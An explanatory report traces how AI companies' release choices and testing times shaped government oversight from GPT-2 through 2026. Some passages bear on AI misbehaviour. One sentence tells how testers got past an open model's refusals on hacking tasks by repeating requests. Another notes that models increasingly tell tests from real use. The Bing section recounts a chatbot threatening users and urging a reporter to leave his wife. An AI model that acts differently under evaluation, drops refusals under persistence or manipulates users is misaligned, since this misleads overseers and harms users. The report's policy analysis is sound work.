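# How fast AI releases have shaped government oversight

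## Releases, risks and oversight: the basic terms

A company that has built an artificial intelligence (AI) model can keep it for its own use, share it with a few partners or release it to the public. Since late 2022, the leading companies have usually released new models to the public soon after building them, and have learned about many of the effects from how people used them. Governments have mostly written their rules afterwards. The kind of oversight that follows depends a good deal on how the company released the model, because some releases cannot be reversed, and on whether the harm has already happened or is still a forecast.

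### Models and the ways to release them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Its layers of simple processing units pass information to one another, and each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the weights then hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with the finished weights has the model, and copying them costs almost nothing.

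Most people use AI models through a system, meaning one or more models plus the software around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that processes the content passing through. A company can fix the surrounding software quickly without retraining a model, for instance by adding a filter or blocking an account. This is possible only while the model runs on computers the company controls.

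Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, to selected users or to everyone. Internal deployment is use inside the company, which can go on for months before a release or without one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though the legal threshold differs from law to law.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks AI releases on six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the company's servers, open to other software through those servers, downloadable, and fully open (weights, training data and code together). Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it is a timetable, while the other five are kinds of access. In a staged release, the company makes the model available in steps, by size or by group of users, and studies the effects between steps. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this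 way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the company can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, unless someone leaks or steals the weights | Everything |
| Selected partners | Access through the company's servers, or sometimes a copy of the weights | Server access; a copy only if the partner cooperates |
| Paid access through the company's servers (an application programming interface, or API) | The ability to send requests from their own software, and sometimes to train the model further for their own purposes | Access for one customer or for all |
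| Public chatbot | A website or app | An account, a feature or the whole service |
| Open weights | A copy to run and alter on their own machines | Future downloads from the company's own page, and nothing that people have already copied |

Limiting a release to partners is less secure than it looks when the partners hold the model's weights themselves. Solaiman calls limits on who may download a model unreliable, because researchers share files and passwords within their circles. In 2022, Stability AI first opened access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

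A company that releases a model with open weights cannot recall every copy. Sites that host the model can delete it, which stops many casual users, but anyone determined can find another copy or keep their own. The company also cannot force people who have the old version to install a fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. The remaining safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which offers little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

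A company that keeps a model on its own servers controls the model, but has less control over whether others gain the same abilities. Other developers can train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this spreads abilities even from models whose weights are private. Rivals also catch up on their own. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model almost seven months older, although AISI ran fewer of those and trusts the comparison less. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months. Withdrawing a dangerous model may therefore delay the spread of its abilities by half a year, perhaps less.

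How many people a release reaches is separate from whether it can be reversed. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a company releases from what people can use in practice. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes at least eight high-end chips, which cost around $200,000 before the cost of servers. Small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. Anyone, including people with bad intentions, can use a well-designed chatbot without special equipment or skill. A closed model offered through a free chatbot can therefore reach more people in its first week than an open model ever does.

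### Oversight before and after release

Before release, the company still holds the only copy, and a government has three main tools. Testing means examining the model for dangerous abilities or failures. Registration requires a company to tell an authority that it, or its model, exists. Licensing bars the company from releasing the model without the authority's consent. Testing alone binds nobody, because someone also needs the power to act on a bad result. For instance, the US order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government access up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). It includes no licensing requirement (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

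After release, oversight usually starts when something goes wrong. A regulator investigates and perhaps fines the company, an injured person sues, or someone files an incident report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends a standing system for incident reports. It argues that even perfectly designed safety rules will miss some harms, and that regulators who learn of them can often act under existing powers.

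Audits before and after release can each catch problems the other misses. Solaiman wanted both, because some effects only appear once a model has users, and by then it may be hard to trace an effect back to one system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a further weakness of tests before release, the "evaluation gap": results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A clean result is therefore only modest evidence of safety, and a bad result is more informative.

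What a regulator can achieve after a model is released depends heavily on how it was released. Suppose an investigation finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to children. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can change it for every user at once. A fine may still influence the company's future releases if it has published the weights, but people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

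Outsiders also rely on two kinds of company document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A system card reports the tests of a particular model, and companies usually publish it on the day they release the model. Models used only inside a company may have no such document, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this internal deployment as an area where policymakers know especially little.

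### Present harm and catastrophic risk

Present harm is harm that people have already documented from AI in use, such as sexual deepfakes, discrimination or injury to a child using a chatbot. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over AI.

These definitions do not sort risks into separate groups, because one is based on evidence and the other on size. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, sort risks by evidence alone. They find clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. They describe the evidence as unclear but growing for large effects on jobs, AI-aided hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Job losses are therefore an uncertain risk but not a catastrophic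 one in the sense above, while a well-documented harm such as fraud could in principle grow very large.

People often call the documented harms "near-term" and the catastrophic ones "speculative" in political argument, but both labels are contested. Experts disagree about the timing. Bommasani and colleagues report that some place the uncertain risks decades away, while others think harm on the scale of a whole society could arrive within months. If the shorter estimates are right, a biological attack is as near-term as the documented harms. "Speculative" suggests that there is no evidence, to which Bommasani and colleagues reply that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That seems right as far as it goes, although physicists understood bombs much better than anyone understands the path from a model's test score to a real attack. They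 also recommend asking about marginal risk, meaning what a model adds to the dangers that search engines and other existing tools already pose.

A risk can also move from one group to the other, as hacking quickly did. In June 2025 it was among the risks with growing evidence. By February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted cybersecurity among the areas with robust evidence, and reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI. Ordinary hacking with AI help had become a present harm, but a cyberattack that causes mass casualties was still a forecast, so different forms of the same risk can belong to different groups.

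The evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from tests of what models can do, not from recorded injuries. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Readers who require a record of injuries before acting will not count this evidence.

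### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of timing oversight is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young and society could still steer it, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Many effects appear only once a technology is in wide use, and by then it is harder to control because people have arranged their work around it and firms have invested in it.

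The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". Models change fast, but evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may choose a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Some companies practise iterative deployment, releasing successive models to the public to learn about risks from real use. This partly addresses the dilemma by producing the missing evidence, but it also creates users, customers and investors who will later resist a change. A hosted chatbot is technically easy to switch off, but doing so becomes hard in every other respect once hundreds of millions of people depend on it.

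Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read the remedies. He advised keeping several options open, preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and watching what he called control cost, the cost of applying a remedy when a decision proves mistaken. This cost varies greatly between forms of release. Withdrawing a model from a handful of partners costs little, but no amount of money could recall open weights. Collingridge also warned that competition narrows the options people consider, and that projects with long lead times and high capital costs respond slowly to mistakes. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them or how to make their say count against powerful interests.

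Regulation has historically worked better than the bleakest form of the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Governments did make car makers clean up their cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Regulators did well where the cause of harm was familiar even if the product was new, as with air pollutants. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where relatively few, technically competent organisations run the equipment and engineers build in several layers of protection.

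General-purpose AI has some of the features that help regulators catch up, since only a few companies can afford to build a frontier model. Otherwise it looks more like the article's hard cases, which include technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, and risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation. Catching up late also works only if the damage can be repaired. The article applies this condition to nature, which must not collapse suddenly or irreversibly before regulators catch up. For AI, the equivalent worry is a release that nobody can take back, or a first disaster too large to serve as a lesson.

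### Timeline

- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes only its smallest version.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- **30 October 2023:** US President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **1 August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models.
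- **20 January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a California law on frontier models.
- **April 2026:** AISI observes some of its largest jumps in AI hacking ability, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.
- **2 June 2026:** US President Donald Trump signs *Executive Order 14409*, on voluntary government access to models before release.
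- **2 August 2026:** Start date in the AI Act for the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

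## How AI companies came to release early and to everyone

### GPT-2, released in stages (2019)

Until 2019, AI researchers usually published their trained models so that others could check the results and build on them. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, broke with this custom on 14 February 2019, when its *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could write a page of coherent prose on many topics. The company worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam.

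OpenAI knew that other groups could build the same thing, but it hoped to give researchers time to work out what they should publish. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also asked governments to track the effects of AI and measure how fast its abilities were growing, so that laboratories and governments would have better evidence for such decisions.

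How much time this gained depended on the cost of copying the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that cost at $50,000 to $100,000 for a team in a hurry, and expected the first copy to take at least a couple of months. Howard, who teaches machine learning, liked the warning period because security researchers also warn defenders before they publish a software flaw. But the price would stop only small organisations, and the user Howard feared most, a foreign government running an election disinformation campaign, could easily afford it.

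Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for publicity. One complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, was that journalists had seen the full model while researchers had not. Zachary Lipton (2019) wrote in a blog post that OpenAI had probably orchestrated the coverage, though its concern might also be sincere. His more serious point was that withholding GPT-2 achieved nothing, because the model was ordinary progress that any of dozens of laboratories might match within a month or two. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios, in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, that the decision slowed research without any real long-term gain in safety. According to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision,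 even though they did not think GPT-2 itself was especially risky.

In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release plan and let selected partners study the full model between steps. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the model's four sizes.

| Release | Parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | None reported |
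| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small difference between the two largest GPT-2 models made OpenAI more willing to publish the last one. An earlier Cornell result, which OpenAI reported in August, was more worrying. In it, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the 72% reflects a human working with the model rather than its raw output.

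GPT-2's text turned out to be hard to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that is wrong 5% of the time would mislabel 50,000 of every million posts. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

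By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Conor Leahy, planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. Another, Vanya Cohen, made an open version. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model delayed countermeasures more than it delayed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output.

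The experiment showed that a company could release a model in stages and that some competitors would cooperate. It showed much less about whether staging could contain a dangerous model, because GPT-2 did little visible harm and others could copy it cheaply. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the same magazine that the exercise was not very useful for this model but might set a precedent. Companies have since held back other models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026.

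### GPT-3 and access through a server (2020–2022)

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was far more capable. OpenAI kept the weights private and began offering access through an API in June 2020. In a post titled *OpenAI API*, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could cut off users who misused it. Restricting access now served both safety and revenue, since OpenAI could use the same controls to block misuse and bill customers.

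Access began with a private trial, and developers needed OpenAI's approval before they could offer an application to the public. Reviewers asked what the application did, who would use it and how open-ended it was. OpenAI thought tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt were "especially susceptible to misuse". It preferred applications with a narrow subject, a length limit or a person checking the output.

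Two years of this produced the best early evidence that companies learn things from real use that they miss in their own tests. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had capped the length of outputs because it expected long misleading articles, but a trial showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. It also found that academic test sets often did not reflect the problems it saw in practice, and admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

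OpenAI gave more people access to its models as its confidence grew. It dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, crediting its progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). It also widened access in stages to DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. It admitted 200 selected users in March 2022, added another 1,000 a week from April, and opened sign-up in September, by which time more than 1.5 million people were using it (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). The company called this approach iterative deployment.

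OpenAI chose the early users, judged the results and decided when to widen access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, had already proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who gets early access. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that pressure.

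### Stable Diffusion and open weights (2022)

On 22 August 2022, while DALL·E 2 still had a waiting list, Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. "They released the whole thing," the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022). The model ran on a home computer with a good graphics card. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described two safeguards: a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a filter for unwanted images that users could adjust.

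Misuse began before the official release, because the weights had leaked during the earlier trial. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records reports that users of the message board 4chan were making pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. In September, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to the White House about the "unsafe release" and asked officials to use any powers they had, including export controls, against it and similar releases (letter reproduced by Vote Smart). Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) defended open image models against her criticism. The weights had been public for a month when she wrote, so new controls could have affected only later models.

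Stability AI responded to the problem in version 2, later that year. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, reasoned that a model trained on both sexual images and pictures of children can combine them, so the developer of an open model must leave one or the other out of the training data. The company removed the sexual images, and The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that some users objected. Stability AI had learned from real use, much as OpenAI had with GPT-3, but users who objected to the change could keep using version 1.

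The release may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to open sign-up for DALL·E 2 in September. OpenAI attributed the decision to better filters, which is plausible, but a free competitor had been out for a month and probably played a part too.

### Galactica, ChatGPT and LLaMA (November 2022 to March 2023)

On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science. It produced fluent scientific text whether or not it was true, and users soon posted examples of nonsense that sounded authoritative. Meta withdrew the demo after three days.

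Less than two weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview". ChatGPT also invented facts, but it stayed online. The way the two companies presented their models probably explains part of the difference. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, for whom false references are close to disqualifying, while OpenAI asked people to help it find the faults in a general chatbot. OpenAI had also trained the model with human feedback to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

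ChatGPT was free in most of the world, as OpenAI's chief executive noted in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*. It reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any previous consumer application, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023). In 2020, OpenAI's reviewers had considered open-ended tools of this kind the most vulnerable to misuse. The company had better filters and more experience by 2022. Still, it had first released DALL·E 2 to 200 people, whereas it opened ChatGPT to the public on the first day.

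Meta tried a limited release with LLaMA, a family of language models announced in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, in early March, someone posted the weights on 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta's case-by-case approval had failed much as Stability AI's trial had.

Researchers at Stanford University soon showed how much others could do with such weights by training the smallest LLaMA model further on answers from one of OpenAI's models. Stanford HAI says the recipe, called Alpaca, greatly reduced the cost of matching the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, the family behind ChatGPT. The researchers published it in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

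### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) explains why the company thought early release was safer. It argues that a laboratory can test only for problems somebody has thought of, and that people will use and abuse a model in ways nobody predicted. The company should therefore test what it can, release the model to a gradually widening group, monitor its use on the company's own servers, and fix many of the mistakes before they affect many people. Gradual release also gives society time to adjust to each improvement, and people who have used the technology can take a better-informed part in decisions about it.

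The claim that real use reveals hidden failures is well supported. GPT-3's users showed OpenAI that it had prepared for the wrong abuses, and it had no obvious way to learn this in a laboratory. Early release works best for finding frequent, visible faults, such as spam. It works less well when the damage builds up slowly or happens away from the company's servers, and it is dangerous when the first failure could be a catastrophe. OpenAI later accepted part of this, telling a US government agency that it now combined iterative deployment with tests for catastrophic risks, and would not release a model it rated as high-risk until safeguards had reduced the danger (OpenAI, 2024).

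Learning from failures also means that somebody suffers them first, and those people may not have agreed to take part. Adults who opened ChatGPT at least chose to, and OpenAI warned them that it made mistakes. OpenAI's rules required users to be 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, but in April 2023, more than four months after launch, the company was still "looking into verification options". People who never used AI products had no choice about being affected by them, such as celebrities whose faces appear in pornographic deepfakes and people who receive machine-written spam. Researchers running drug trials ask participants for consent, and outside bodies review the trials, but nothing similar covered the public release of a chatbot.

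People already disagreed over GPT-2 about whether society would adjust in time. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared the model to Photoshop. It argued that fake photographs would have been very effective propaganda a century ago, but people now know that photographs can be faked, and they would learn the same about text. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The response to ChatGPT gives the optimists some support, at least on awareness. By March 2023, Stanford HAI saw growing demand for AI policy among leading politicians, though little law had followed.

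The pace of adjustment also depends on more than one company. OpenAI can leave six months between its own models, but competitors learn from each release what is possible and what customers want. Howard had made this point about GPT-2, arguing that the hard part of a technical advance is usually showing that it can be done. After ChatGPT came out, Microsoft and Google rushed to release their own chatbots. Releasing models early to give society time to adjust can therefore shorten the time between releases across the industry. It is hard to say by how much, because the other companies were already developing similar models and might have released them soon anyway.

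The promise that gradual release will keep surprises small depends on what grows gradually, the technology's abilities or its number of users. ChatGPT was a modest technical step, since developers could already use closely related models through the API. OpenAI's description of "a steadily broadening group of people" fits GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 well, but it fits ChatGPT poorly because tens of millions of people were using it before OpenAI could have studied the first few thousand.

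None of this reasoning applies easily to open weights, because the developer cannot monitor, correct or recall the copies. OpenAI gave the US government the example of state-backed hackers whom it and Microsoft had found using its models and shut out. That would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. A company can still publish weights in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and stop if an early stage goes badly.

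### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights argue separately that releasing them lets other people examine the model, whether or not the developer learns anything. API customers see only the model's answers, while researchers with the weights can study how it produces them, repeat an experiment exactly and test a fix. Even OpenAI, which sells closed models, told the US government that open weights had helped academic research and let people run models on their own devices or adapt them to their needs.

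Outside scrutiny became more valuable as companies published less. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but published the model's size and a description of its data. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report. To judge GPT-4, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account and on what they could learn by asking the model questions.

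The other argument for openness is that if a few companies hold all the capable models, they have the power to decide who may use them, for what and at what price. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example of languages with little written text, whose speakers can adapt an open model trained on other languages. Howard thought openness would also help people fighting disinformation, because a large community of volunteers could find and answer it better than one company could.

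In 2020, OpenAI argued that a cheap hosted service would do more to spread the benefits of GPT-3 than releasing the weights, because small businesses could not run the model themselves. That is a good argument about access, but it leaves OpenAI in control. A business that builds on an API depends on a supplier who can change the terms or close its account, using the same power that lets the supplier stop a criminal.

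At the time of GPT-2, a competent team could copy a leading model for $100,000, so withholding the weights gave little protection and gave the developer little lasting power. As the cost of copying rose, withholding gave more of both. The release of Stable Diffusion's weights helped both people who built new tools and people who made sexual deepfakes, because both needed a copy they could alter without asking permission.

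### What was normal by spring 2023

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 shows what a careful launch looked like by then. The company spent more than six months testing and adjusting the finished model, with help from outside experts. It then opened GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, offered it to other businesses and planned to fix problems as they appeared. Other developers released their models differently. Anthropic began with an invitation-only release of its chatbot, Claude, in the same week of March, while others, including Tsinghua University in China, published their models' weights. OpenAI no longer had to explain why it was giving the public a powerful model with faults it had not yet found, whereas in 2019 it had needed to explain why it was holding one back.

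Companies made these choices themselves and also wrote the guidance. In 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published *Best practices for deploying language models*, which advised companies to document known weaknesses and share what they learned about misuse. No public authority had approved ChatGPT before its launch, and no US law required one to. The neutral release board proposed in 2021 did not exist. OpenAI now wrote that regulation was needed to make sure companies tested their models.

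Governments were only starting to gather the information that OpenAI had urged them to collect four years earlier. Britain announced a task force on foundation models in March 2023. US Senator Mark Warner wrote to AI companies that spring to ask what limits they placed on outside access to their models and how they watched for misuse. Senator Warner's office (2023) requested answers by 26 May, almost six months after ChatGPT's release.

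## How competition shortens testing before release

As of spring 2023, the leading AI companies decided for themselves how long to test a model before release. A company that tests for an extra month risks losing customers to its rivals, while many of the people the tests protect will never buy anything from it. Competition can therefore lead companies to test less than they would without rivals.

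### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this pressure as a game in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model is of a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the game, *n* teams compete. Each team has a random ability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety.

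A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is hostility. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range µ sets how much ability counts. When µ is large, a careless team can rarely make up for lower ability by taking risks, and when µ is small, cutting corners can decide the race.

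The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The team also takes a loss, because it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n* and would now win with a slightly more dangerous AI. That costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

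*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the chance is 80%. A team in the larger field wins less often, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it does. The same equations, with µ still at 1, give these chances of disaster:

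| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of ability can raise the risk because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking chances. When everyone's ability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it sets its safety level at the gap in ability between them divided by *e*, the level of hostility. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 in a fully hostile race therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. But at the lower level of hostility, teams that know everyone's ability are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team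 knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot, because a weak team then rarely wins in a large field.

AI companies most closely match the last row of the table, because they publish test scores and rivals can tell from every release roughly how far ahead its developer is.

The percentages mean little for a real chatbot. The game has a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies release models several times a year and share the market. It has no customers, courts or regulators. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the game also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. A company whose chatbot misbehaves usually suffers more embarrassment than its rivals, which gives it a reason for caution that the game leaves out. Few companies would consider a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. The direction of the effects still applies,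 because more rivals, more hostility and a narrower lead all give companies more reason to be less cautious.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of a catastrophe, however large, need not stop competitors from racing. In its model, players race regardless because they lose so much by coming second and the catastrophe falls so evenly on everyone. A company that waits could still suffer a disaster that its rival causes, so waiting gives it little protection.

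### When caution pays

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most plausible explanation is that drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Customers avoid a company with a bad reputation, injured people sue it and regulators punish it. These pressures raise the lowest safety standard a company can get away with.

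Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, expected the same pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm falls on people who are not customers. Lawsuits also deter companies less as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If this is right, competing companies should have good reasons to test for faults that annoy paying users, but much weaker reasons to test for rare disasters or harm to other people.

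The argument depends on whether being first brings a real advantage, which Askell and colleagues do not take for granted. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer. ChatGPT's rapid growth made the advantage of going first look large, though it may not last.

Where the advantage is real, companies would all be better off if they kept up their safety work together, and they could go on competing over everything else. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make this more likely:

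- the companies trust one another;
- they all gain a lot if everyone is careful;
- a careful company loses little if a rival cheats;
- the cheat gains little;
- everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful.

They also recommend opening more of AI development to outside oversight. This need not conflict with the race model's warning about information, which concerns how capable rivals are. A company hurries when it learns that a rival is close behind in ability, but it can take its time if it learns that the rival is still running safety tests. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy about ability can get in the way of trust.

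### Bing and Bard, February 2023

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know his company had made Google dance. In April, Nico Grant and Karen Weise of the New York Times reported that a Microsoft executive had argued in an email to colleagues that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things Microsoft could fix later.

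Bing's chatbot soon threatened some users, and in a two-hour conversation it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft replied that very long conversations could confuse the model and that it could not have discovered such behaviour in a laboratory. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation. The quick repair supports the case for learning from real use. Microsoft's claim about laboratory testing is less convincing, because testers can also hold two-hour conversations.

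Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried it before the launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment's finding that it was not ready. The manager replied that a group of senior leaders had decided on a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

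### Testing time at OpenAI, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests were complete but had not been done in the best way.

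The Wall Street Journal added in September that staff had been given nine days for testing, and that executives wanted to get ahead of Google's conference. According to the newspaper's sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The company's published report, which came out almost three months after the model, rated persuasion as borderline "medium", which OpenAI's rules allowed for release. Based on that rating, longer testing would probably not have stopped the launch, but OpenAI had set the launch date before it knew the result.

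In April 2025, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine its newest models from months to days. Eight people familiar with the testing blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient, automated tests.

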